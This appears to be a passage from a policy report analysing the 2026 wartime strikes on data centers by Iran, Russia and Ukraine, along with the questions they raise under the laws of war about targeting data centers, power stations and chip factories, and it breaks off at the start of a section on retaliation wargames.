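In 2026 three states at war attacked data centers, setting more direct precedents than attacks on reactors, power grids and chip factories. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March. Russia began a campaign against Ukraine's data centers in September, and Ukraine struck data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in October. Identifying the attackers didn't take months of forensic work, so the governments involved could go straight to deciding how serious the strikes were and how to respond.

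### Amazon's losses and Iran's threats

On March 1, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a later strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Amazon told customers the strikes had damaged the sites and disrupted their power supply, and that fire suppression systems had caused water damage. In September the company concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only at two of these sites. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or by copying whatever they could still reach.

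Amazon has promised to replace the damaged equipment, but Martin points out that it cannot promise customers that its equipment won't be damaged again. Neither can Microsoft, Oracle or Google, which also have data centers in the area. Insurance there has become more expensive. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

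Iran has also explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. Its planners first envisaged a ten-square-mile site, but by the time Martin wrote in October the project was reportedly under review. If the review leads to a smaller campus, or one somewhere else, Iran will have set back a major project without hitting it. None of the other 2026 campaigns came as close to the threat behind MAIM, but the October warning depended on whether the war resumed, not on how capable anyone's AI became.

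The Gulf strikes are weak evidence of how the United States, the Emirates or Bahrain would classify an isolated attack on a data center. Iran was bombarding the Emirates and Bahrain more widely, and the United States was already at war with Iran, so none of the three governments had to decide whether damage to a few buildings would alone justify force.

### Russia's "digital detox"

Russia's campaign was longer and hit smaller targets. It began in mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). A strike on September 23 cut off fixed-line internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026). The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet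 outages* (2026) reports that Russia damaged equipment at two web-hosting companies and an internet provider overnight.

Some of the Ukrainian data centers that Russia attacked occupied part of an ordinary office building in Kyiv, not a warehouse full of AI chips. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two such buildings. One, which Russia hit on September 25, housed a data center of the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. The other housed a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down the next day, interrupting several television channels.

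Attacks on targets in cities also harm bystanders. The September 25 attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026), though that toll is for the attack as a whole. Two days later Russian forces struck a Kyiv data center twice in one morning and injured three people, two of them children, President Volodymyr Zelensky said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). On September 28 a drone set fire to a building of the National Academy of Sciences, killing one person. An office of the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom is nearby, as is the German embassy, so a drone that missed by a few streets could have drawn a NATO member into the war.

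Russia's Defense Ministry gave a military reason for each strike it announced. It said that the Datagroup site processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces (Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026)). On September 27 it said that drones had hit data centers of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). Three days later it announced a strike on De Novo, which it called one of the main internet exchange points serving the Ukrainian military (Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026)).

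Two Ukrainians quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) thought that civilians were the real target. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said that Moscow wanted to cut the networks that carry air raid alerts, and the founder of MiroHost, one of the hosting companies that Russia hit, said that the aim was to disrupt business and spread panic. Their view is compatible with a military aim, since the same network carries military and civilian messages, but that does not settle whether the network was a lawful target.

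Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said "all infrastructure is at risk" and would remain so until the war ended. He didn't treat data centers as a special case. When he spoke, Russia had been bombing Ukraine's power grid for years.

### Ukraine's answer

On the night of October 7 to 8, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Yandex data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow. Nobody was hurt, but the site shut down completely. On October 9, drones disabled part of a second Yandex site, in Kaluga, and on October 11 they shut down a third, in Vladimir. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones and announced the Kaluga hit, says Kaluga is Yandex's largest data center, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Together the three sites have a capacity of about 115 megawatts.

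Ukraine then struck data centers used by companies other than Yandex. The Associated Press report *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026) describes strikes on an AI hub of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, in Balakovo on October 14, and on a St. Petersburg data center that serves the social network VKontakte on October 18. Martin writes that the Sberbank site was still under construction.

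Russia also continued its strikes, hitting a data center in Odesa and a bank's facility in Kyiv on October 10. On October 19, a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center, but the company again kept serving its customers from backup sites.

| Date (2026) | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 1 and soon after | Iran | Amazon, two sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain | Permanent loss of data that customers kept only at two of the sites |
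| September 23–24 | Russia | Internet and hosting companies in Kyiv | About 100,000 households offline, servers destroyed |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Damage, services moved to backup sites |
| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown, television channels off the air |
| September 27 | Russia | Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Loss of military internet access, by Russia's account |
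| September 30 | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | A hit, by Russia's account |
| Confirmed October 1 | Russia | dline.ua, Kyiv | Destruction |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown |
| October 10 | Russia | Tenet, Odesa; UkrSibbank, Kyiv | Unclear |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to an unfinished AI hub |
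| October 18 | Ukraine | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Undisclosed damage |
| October 19 | Russia | Datagroup | Destruction beyond repair |
| Announced December 7 | Russia | Ukrtelecom, Kharkiv | A hit, by Russia's account |

The table leaves out some smaller strikes. Between late September and October 8, Russia damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The owner of dline.ua confirmed to a radio station that it had lost its Kyiv site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026).

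Ukraine's strikes caused far more disruption per site. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 business customers. The outages affected email, payments, taxi bookings and food orders, and some people's smart home devices stopped working. Several arbitration courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Within two days of the first strike, Yandex changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone attacks.

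Part of the reason is where each country keeps its data. Ukraine has stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia requires companies to store data at home, which puts all of it within reach of Ukrainian drones. Some Russian companies have since looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article in UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian government backs. If they move their backups there, Ukraine would have to attack a third country to reach them, as Russia already would to reach the data Ukraine stores abroad, and a national border is a much clearer limit on attacks than any distinction between kinds of data center.

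Yandex had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its six data centers, but it then lost the use of all or part of three within four days. If each site independently had a 1% chance of a disabling accident in any year, the chance of three or more sites having one in the same year would be about one in 50,000. A plan based on those odds is sensible against fires and floods but nearly useless against an enemy who chooses the targets. The same arithmetic could help a government that suspects covert sabotage, because several sites are unlikely to fail within days of each other by chance, unless they share a supplier or have all just installed the same faulty software.

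In November, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud but could not recover the other 2.84%, which may amount to about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The company blamed severe equipment damage and those customers' lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost no data. Amazon's experience was similar, and in both cases the permanent loss of data depended more on whether customers kept backups than on the weapon used.

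On December 7 the Russian Defense Ministry said that its forces had struck an Ukrtelecom data center in Kharkiv that provided communications for the Ukrainian military, along with electrical substations that supported arms production (Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026)). The reason was the same as in September, but the announcement no longer included jokes about a detox.

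### The damage to Russian AI

At first the October strikes seemed to have set Russian AI back severely. Yandex kept two of its three supercomputers in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir. One of them, Chervonenkis, had ranked 19th in the world in 2021. Mikhail Klimarev, head of a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". Martin also expected a setback, because the chips would be hard to replace.

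On October 26, Yandex said that the drones had not damaged any of its three supercomputers and that it had moved them all to new sites, where it was setting them up again to run its services and train language models (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers and investors, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. But if the statement is accurate, the most valuable AI hardware survived, and the strikes harmed AI training mainly by delaying it while the computers were switched off.

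Yandex moved its supercomputers out within 18 days of the first strike. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that the three machines work independently, so they need not be in the same place. Data centers cannot be moved when threatened, as Martin observes, but operators can move hardware that survives an attack if another building with enough power is available.

Other parts of the Russian AI industry fared worse. Yandex's virtual assistant and several AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption, and Sberbank's planned hub will presumably open late. The industry was already short of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The newspaper reports that the damaged facilities made up roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity and that most services were working again by November 11, although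 full repairs could take up to six months.

The 11% probably refers to Yandex's 115 megawatts, in which case Russia's data centers have a total capacity of about one gigawatt, no more than a single large AI campus. A Kremlin-aligned university has estimated that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. Martin therefore expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI competition.

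### "They started it"

Each president described his own side as the one responding. On October 8, Zelensky told reporters that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and was still doing so. "We always respond in kind," he said. He offered no military reason for the Sasovo strike and said he could not give all the details. By contrast, Ukraine had justified its attacks on chip factories by pointing to the Russian weapons that used the chips.

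The timing of the data center strikes supports Zelensky's claim that Ukraine was retaliating. The first strike on Yandex came 15 days after the Russian strike that cut off 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Benson writes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) that Ukraine had not previously made Russian data centers part of its campaign. But that campaign was already months old and aimed at infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depended on, so Yandex would have been an obvious next target even if Russia had left Ukrainian data centers alone. Ukraine may have timed the strike as retaliation, or Zelensky may only have explained it that way.

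Russian officials took longer to decide how to describe the strikes. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, spoke of an "unprecedented attack" and discussed with the Defense Ministry how to protect Yandex. On October 13, the Kremlin's spokesman said that the government was discussing them. Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity the next day, but in the public part he talked about threats from abroad without mentioning the drones.

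Putin did not comment until October 15, when the founder of the online retailer Wildberries brought up Ukrainian attacks on the company's warehouses. He replied that Ukraine had made the first move and "shouldn't have started it," that Russia had begun to respond, and that the Ukrainians were now "squealing" about strikes on energy facilities and other sites, including data centers.

Putin's "it" is ambiguous. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) takes him to mean Ukraine's strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. If so, he had the order of events backward. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) says he could equally have meant Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers. His wording fits that reading a little better, because Ukrainians would be complaining about damage to their own data centers. He would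 then have meant that Ukraine started by attacking businesses such as Wildberries, and that Russia's strikes on data centers were part of its response.

That would make the strikes retaliation, although the Defense Ministry had presented them in September as strikes on military communications. Russia could have both motives, but they imply different limits on the attacks. If it hits data centers because they carry military traffic, it has a reason to continue for as long as the war lasts, whereas Ukraine could hope to stop punitive attacks by leaving Russian companies alone.

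Who attacked first depends largely on how each side classifies the targets. If only data centers count, Russia did. Putin seems to have counted attacks on the economy as a whole, and even then he chose a starting point that suited him. The Associated Press reports that Ukraine attacked Russian oil refineries in retaliation for Russian strikes on its power grid and other vital infrastructure. Without an agreed starting point, each government can see its latest strike as making the two sides even, while its enemy sees it as a new offense.

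### What retaliation in kind did and did not limit

The exchange of strikes partly fits Schelling's advice to retaliate against a similar target. Ukraine openly answered strikes on data centers by striking data centers. Neither side claimed that these attacks had opened a new stage of the war, and there is no sign that they changed how the rest of it was fought.

But matching the type of target did little to limit the damage. Russia had mostly hit internet providers and hosting companies, some of which had backup sites elsewhere. Ukraine's reply shut down or damaged half the data centers of a company that much of Russia uses every day. Russia used drones against Kyivstar in September and a ballistic missile against Datagroup in October. Both governments could say that they were still answering attacks on data centers with attacks on data centers, even as the attacks got heavier. By late September,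 Russia had broken the simpler rule against attacking data centers at all, and it was still striking them in December.

Reciprocity was also selective, because Ukraine was willing to copy Russia's choice of buildings but not everything Russia did. When Zelensky spoke about Sasovo, he also talked about Russian strikes on Pryluky and Kramatorsk, which had killed about 60 people, five of them children. He promised a response to those too, but said that Kyiv would never target children. His remarks also suggest that his government, under bombardment, considered the loss of a data center much less serious than the loss of an apartment block or a bus full of passengers.

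Of the countries whose data centers these campaigns hit, only Russia has nuclear weapons, so its behavior is the best available test of whether a data center is a nuclear red line. Putin mentioned data centers together with energy facilities, and Meduza's account of the speech contains no nuclear threat. Russia's replies were conventional, and even Medvedev, in his November article, saw no direct need for a nuclear strike. But Russia had little at stake in these data centers. If Yandex's account is right, the company did not even lose the machines on which it trains its AI. Russia's response therefore does not rule out that another data center could be a nuclear red line.

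Both episodes also took place during ongoing wars. Russia and Ukraine had long been on the rung of Kahn's ladder for large conventional war, so a drone strike on another building did not move them up. The same strike between two countries at peace would move them up several rungs at once. Zelensky could confirm the attack on Sasovo within a day because admitting it carried almost no risk for him. A peacetime saboteur would have strong reason to deny involvement, and the victim would have to establish who was responsible before it could respond in kind.

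The victim might then struggle to find a matching target. The United States could answer a Chinese attack on an American AI campus by attacking a Chinese one, but many countries have no comparable site. A state without large data centers could attack those of others without fearing retaliation in kind, as Iran's threats against the Gulf's AI projects suggest. The victim would have to choose another target, such as a port, a refinery or a military base, and its reply would be less clear than a matching one.

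None of the strikes hit a leading AI developer's main training site. Yandex could move its three supercomputers to separate places because they worked independently. If drones disabled a site whose chips must all run together, the owner might save most of the chips but have nowhere to run them together. The government that depended on the project would have to decide how to respond while its rival's training continued. Russia, the Emirates and Bahrain did not face that decision in 2026.

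## Whether data centers are lawful targets in war

Zelensky described the strike on Sasovo as a response in kind, while Russia's Defense Ministry gave a military reason for each strike it announced. Of the two, only the military reason matters legally during a war. In peacetime, the victim must decide whether it has suffered an armed attack, which would allow it to use force. Once fighting has begun, lawyers ask whether each strike hit a military objective, meaning something the enemy may lawfully attack. Just Security points out that these rules bind the aggressor and the victim equally, so neither can excuse a strike on a civilian building by saying that the other started the war.

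Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective. Russia and Ukraine have joined the treaty. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the definition binds them as customary law. An object is a military objective only if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Anything else is a civilian object, which nobody may deliberately attack. Things that serve civilians and armed forces at once are usually called "dual-use", but this is not a separate legal category.

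### A bank, a hospital and an army in one building

Suppose a commercial data center hosts a bank's payment system, a hospital's patient records and an army's software for finding targets in drone footage. The army uses 5% of the servers.

That small share doesn't affect whether the building contributes to military action. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt, the Tallinn Manual's general editor, writes that a power plant supplying a command post contributes even if nearly all its output goes to civilians. What the army uses the building for matters more. Finding targets clearly counts as a contribution, but storing the personnel files of park rangers on the army's payroll would not.

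The advantage from an attack must be concrete and military. Slowing the army's strikes qualifies, but frightening the public or pushing the government toward negotiations does not. The advantage must also exist at the time of the attack. If the army moves its software elsewhere and doesn't plan to return, the building becomes a civilian object again. Cloud customers can move their work without anyone outside noticing, so intelligence about a data center may go out of date much faster than intelligence about a bridge.

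If a data center building qualifies as a military objective, most lawyers treat all of it as one, including any servers used by banks or hospitals. Schmitt is among a minority who think the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. Both groups assess each building separately, so one army contract doesn't make an entire AI campus a target.

Even a strike on a military objective is unlawful if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or property damage excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule, called proportionality, gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Governments also disagree about which harm counts. When the civilian parts of a target can't be attacked separately from the rest, the United States and Israel exclude damage to those parts, while the International Committee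 of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, includes it.

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | ICRC view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths of staff or neighbors | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths of patients after the hospital loses its records | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Destruction of the bank's and hospital's servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Loss of the bank's data | Does not count | Disputed |
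| A few days without payments | Does not count | Does not count |

Payments are in the last row because lawyers agree that mere inconvenience is not harm. But an attacker may be unable to tell in advance which of the two an attack will cause. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026) reports that the Yandex outages affected glucose monitors, which warn people with diabetes of dangerous blood sugar levels. An attacker has to consider only the harm it could foresee, and cloud companies don't publish which customers use which building, so those customers may have less legal protection.

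The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. The ICRC considers it unlawful to destroy the building with a missile if hackers could cut off the army's software and leave everything else running. The attacker might have to strike when few staff are present, or warn the hospital first, unless a warning would defeat the purpose of the attack.

Data center staff are civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that engineers could lose their protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities. That would be a drastic conclusion for most of them, since lawyers do not generally treat even arms factory workers as fighters.

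### Judging the strikes of 2026

Whether Iran could lawfully attack the Amazon sites depends mainly on whether they were being used for military work, and public evidence does not show whether they were. Amazon is one of four companies that share a large cloud contract with the US military. Just Security argues that the contract alone does not make a site a lawful target, because the particular building must serve the armed forces or be expected to. US rules generally require military data to be stored in the United States or on US bases. It is more plausible that the military ran AI models in the Gulf than that it stored data there, because computing close to the fighting reduces delays.

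Iran had an obvious motive to disrupt American military AI. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) cites reports that AI-assisted systems helped American forces find and rank about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. But no public evidence shows that those systems ran on the Amazon sites.

Iran's explanation for the strikes weakened its legal case. State television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish what a building is used for before hitting it and, on the prevailing view, must treat it as civilian if in doubt. Just Security concludes that the strikes were unlawful if the sites were neither in military use nor almost certain to be put to military use later, but that the public facts do not allow a definite verdict.

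In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, published the same month, Moffet and Travers go further and call the strikes likely war crimes because there is no public sign of military use. They add that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran soon afterward, but that there is too little information to judge those attacks. Just Security's caution is easier to defend, because information about the Amazon sites is also scarce and the legality of the strikes depends on what Iranian commanders could reasonably conclude from what they knew.

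Moffet and Travers also argue that a missile strike on a shared data center risks being indiscriminate, because a missile can't hit the military servers without hitting the civilian ones. They rely on a Tallinn Manual rule about cyberattacks, where the attacker may have a more precise tool. If the whole building is a military objective, as most lawyers would say, a strike aimed at it isn't indiscriminate just because it destroys everything inside. The civilian losses then count in the proportionality assessment.

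Russia has said that the Ukrainian data centers it hit were, for example, processing intelligence and carrying military traffic. If so, they would meet the definition of a military objective. Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so Ukraine cannot justify striking a civilian data center by pointing to Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. But a wish to retaliate doesn't make a strike unlawful if the target was a military objective, and Ukraine may have had unpublished intelligence that its Yandex target was one.

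*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions about these attacks and both governments' justifications. ANNA News, a partisan Russian outlet, picked out the part that suited Moscow. Its article *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России* (2026) reports Milanovic and Schmitt as arguing that Ukraine's strikes may violate the law because Ukraine offered no evidence of military use, but the headline states the violation as fact.

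Damage to Russia's AI industry would not be enough to justify a strike, because the advantage has to be military. Ukraine also could not treat Yandex as a single target, because each site needs its own justification. After Ukrainian drones hit two warehouses of the retailer Wildberries in July, Zelensky said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones. If so, they were probably lawful targets. But Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* observes that the same campaign included an operation against the company's payment systems and contact centers, which suggests that the real target was the company as a whole. The strikes on three Yandex sites in four days raise the same suspicion.

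### The defender's duties

The state under attack must also take feasible precautions to protect its civilians from the effects of attacks, and most of these work only if prepared in advance. Klonowska and Schmitt warn in *Data Centers at War* (2026) that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face in a war.

A government can keep its military work out of commercial data centers, as South Korea does with a dedicated defense center. When North Korean hackers attacked that center, civilian services were unaffected. A government can also put military work in separate buildings or in self-contained modules like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon, or at least keep it out of buildings that host computing for hospitals and banks. Moffet and Travers consider physical separation a duty and compare shared data centers to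 a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires physical separation. Israel argues that commercial providers offer it computing power that government data centers can't match.

Separation also has a military disadvantage. An enemy can easily justify attacking a building that only the army uses, and once it identifies that building, it no longer has to guess where to strike. Sharing a building with a hospital might deter some attackers, but the building can still be a lawful target. Even if the defender neglects its duties, the attacker must still obey the rules on proportionality and precautions.

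### Backups, data and models in training

Lawyers disagree about whether a data center is still a lawful target when its data is backed up elsewhere. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, argues that destroying one server may offer no definite military advantage if the same information exists in several places, in which case the server would not be a lawful target. UNIDIR argues that backups should play no part in assessing the advantage. Just Security says that destroying one copy still brings a definite but smaller advantage, which justifies less harm to civilians.

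Just Security's position seems the most workable, because an attacker can decide whether the building is a target without knowing exactly how many copies exist. A defender still benefits from keeping backups. If losing a building would interrupt the army's software for only ten minutes, the attacker could hardly justify killing twenty people there. An attacker that planned to destroy every copy could claim a larger advantage from the campaign, but it would also have to account for the civilian harm at every site.

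States also disagree about whether data is itself an "object". If it is, civilian data has the same protection as a civilian building, and military data is a possible target. Otherwise, erasing a bank's records without damaging any equipment may not count as attacking a civilian object. France said in 2019 that civilian content, such as banking and medical data, is protected. Israel said in 2020 that only tangible things are objects, and most of the Tallinn experts took the same view. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* argues that data can be a target.

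Russian hackers have used more than 15 types of wiper, software designed to destroy data and systems, against Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024). It notes that Additional Protocol I gives little help in deciding whether data is an object, since the protocol defines civilian objects only as those that are not military objectives. A model's weights are data, so on the Israeli view hackers could erase a civilian company's most valuable model in wartime without attacking an object, provided that the computers still worked. The dispute matters less for a drone strike, because the servers are objects on any view.

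The hardest case is an AI model still in training that an army might use later. A building's "purpose" in Article 52(2) means its intended future use. Schmitt requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military will use the building, and says that ease of conversion to military use isn't enough. Alcala and Nasu are more permissive. They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that exceptionally powerful computers may qualify because they could run battlefield simulations. They compare these computers to El Capitan, the American supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons.

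By Alcala and Nasu's reasoning, a large AI data center could become a target as soon as a war began, even if the armed forces had never used it. Schmitt's stricter test would protect most such sites unless the attacker had evidence of a specific plan to use the site militarily. His test fits the word "purpose" better, since a typical commercial AI campus lacks El Capitan's declared military role. But governments increasingly buy AI models from the companies that own the largest campuses, so evidence of planned military use will get easier to find.

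Timing also makes an attack harder to justify, because an enemy that wants to stop a dangerous model must usually strike before the model exists, when its future military use is hardest to prove. According to Just Security, having trained a military AI in the past does not make a data center a lawful target. Once training ends, the developer can copy the model to other sites, so bombing the original one accomplishes little unless the developer still uses it to run or update the model.

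### Power stations and reactors

Power stations have been targets in many wars, and the same test applies to them. A station that supplies a military base can be a lawful target even if it also heats homes. But the attacker must consider each plant and substation separately and can't declare the whole grid a military objective. It must also count the deaths it should expect if hospitals lose power or homes go cold.

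The Public International Law & Policy Group (2025) says that a target's military use must be specific and that the attack must yield a definite military gain. Russia's explanations for bombing Ukraine's grid do not meet this standard. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russian forces were hitting targets they believed were "associated with the military complex", according to the Star Tribune, which also reported the ninth major attack since October on one Ukrainian company's thermal plants. That explanation is too broad because almost any power station is associated with the military in some way.

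The International Criminal Court has issued arrest warrants for three senior Russian officers and a defense minister over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* describes. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that Russia had attacked civilian objects and that, where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. On that reasoning, a power station's dual use does not by itself make an attack on it lawful.

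A claims commission took a more lenient view of Ethiopia's bombing of a power station in 2000, during its war with Eritrea. The commission held that the station was a military objective even though it was not yet in regular service, and counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as a military advantage. Schmitt objects that this ignores the word "military" in "military advantage". If other courts adopted the commission's reasoning, a state could lawfully bomb a rival's unfinished AI campus to force concessions.

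Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even if they are military objectives, when the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses this protection only if it provides power in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The article does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors, so it would not have protected Natanz or Osirak.

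AI developers increasingly want nuclear power. In 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If an army used such a campus in a war, the enemy would struggle to justify attacking the reactor, because it could usually hit the campus or the power lines instead. But Article 56 of Additional Protocol I also protects military objectives near a nuclear station if attacking them could cause a release of radiation. A campus next to a reactor may therefore have more legal protection than one beside a gas plant. To discourage governments from exploiting this, the treaty requires them to try to avoid putting military objectives near nuclear stations.

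China has joined the treaty, but the United States has not, so Article 56 would not apply between them. They would have to follow only a weaker customary rule, which requires "particular care" in attacking such plants.

### Chip factories and industry that sustains a war

Kremniy El's missile parts contribute directly to military action. A factory that mostly makes chips for phones and data centers is a harder case. Schmitt discusses a comparable example, a warehouse of ordinary electronic parts. The parts stay civilian if they merely could end up in drones, but if the warehouse regularly sends parts to military customers, it contributes to military action through its current use.

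A leading chip factory that regularly supplied weapons makers would therefore pass the first part of the test, even if 99% of its output went to civilians. An attack that stopped those deliveries would probably also bring a definite military advantage, although the army might not feel the shortage for months. Proportionality would do little to protect the factory's other customers, because it covers deaths and injuries, including those of the factory's workers, and damaged property, but not a worldwide shortage of computers.

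The link to weapons is weaker if the factory makes only AI chips. The chips must reach a data center, the data center must train a useful model, the army must adopt it, and the model must improve military operations. If a commander were 80% sure of each step, given the ones before it, the chance that all four held would be about 41%. No treaty sets a minimum probability, but such a chain would look like a speculative justification for an attack.

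The United States accepts a less direct link between a target and the fighting than most countries do. Under its military manual, an object can be a target if it contributes to either an enemy's ability to fight or its "war-sustaining" capability, which could include oil exports that pay for a war. Most governments and scholars reject this standard because it could make a target of nearly every business that pays taxes, since taxes can buy weapons.

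The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026), by Casey Biggerstaff, a US Army lawyer, defends a narrower version. Biggerstaff quotes a former Pentagon general counsel who accepts that each additional link in the causal chain makes the military advantage less certain. But if a government depends heavily on one source of income, an attacker may be able to trace the money to military operations. Ukraine's security service says oil provides around 90% of Russia's defense budget.

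Chip exports could play a similar role in a country's economy, and so could AI services if growth came to depend on them. An enemy could then cite the Pentagon's manual to justify bombing American data centers. The American view might therefore expose the United States more than any other country, since Moffet and Travers estimate that it has 45% of the world's more than 12,000 data centers.

### Whether wartime strikes make peacetime strikes easier

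Some observers expect the 2026 strikes to weaken restraint outside war. *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (Phillips O'Brien, 2026) predicts that states will come to see data centers as effective and legitimate strategic targets, and will almost certainly attack them in conflicts short of war too. In an essay for Inkstick, Lokker and Moyer argue more generally that attacks on civilian infrastructure erode the norm against such attacks and make further escalation easier.

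The contrary view relies on the separation between the two bodies of law. Bombing an air base in peacetime is an outrage, even though the base would be a lawful target in almost any war. The same separation protects a country that hosts another's military data. Until Microsoft cut off access in 2025, an Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on servers in the Netherlands. Those servers might have met the definition of a military objective, but a strike on them would have been an attack on a NATO member that was not in the war. UNIDIR warns that a state determined to cut off its enemy's cloud services might strike a host country anyway.

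Russia's and Iran's justifications also partly support the contrary view. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. Russia and Iran claimed that the data centers they hit served enemy forces, and neither claimed that data centers are fair targets in general. Putin's remark that Ukraine "shouldn't have started it" is less reassuring, because a government can use that excuse in peacetime too.

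A wartime precedent is most likely to spread to peacetime if governments accept the broad reading of "purpose". If a powerful AI data center is a military objective because of what an army might do with it later, its owner's rivals could call it a military threat before any war. Supporters of MAIM already make much the same argument for sabotage. Article 2(4) would still forbid the attack, but the attacker could more easily tell its public and allies that it had hit a weapon.

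## Wargames and survey experiments on retaliation

Real attacks, such as those on the Kremniy El chip factory, differ in too many ways to show exactly why a government reacted as it did. In survey experiments and wargames, researchers can vary one detail and keep the rest the same. A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different versions of one story and compares their answers. A wargame puts people into an invented crisis, often in teams that must agree on a plan. Much of this work tests the cyber firebreak, the idea that people treat hacking as milder than bombing even when both do the same harm.

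### The same damage by different means

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run several of these experiments. Her slides from the research company NSI (2018) describe a survey of Americans about an attack on a US power plant. Its nine versions paired each means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). Respondents said whether they supported air strikes in return. This design meant that any difference in support for air strikes after hacking and after bombing could not come from the damage.

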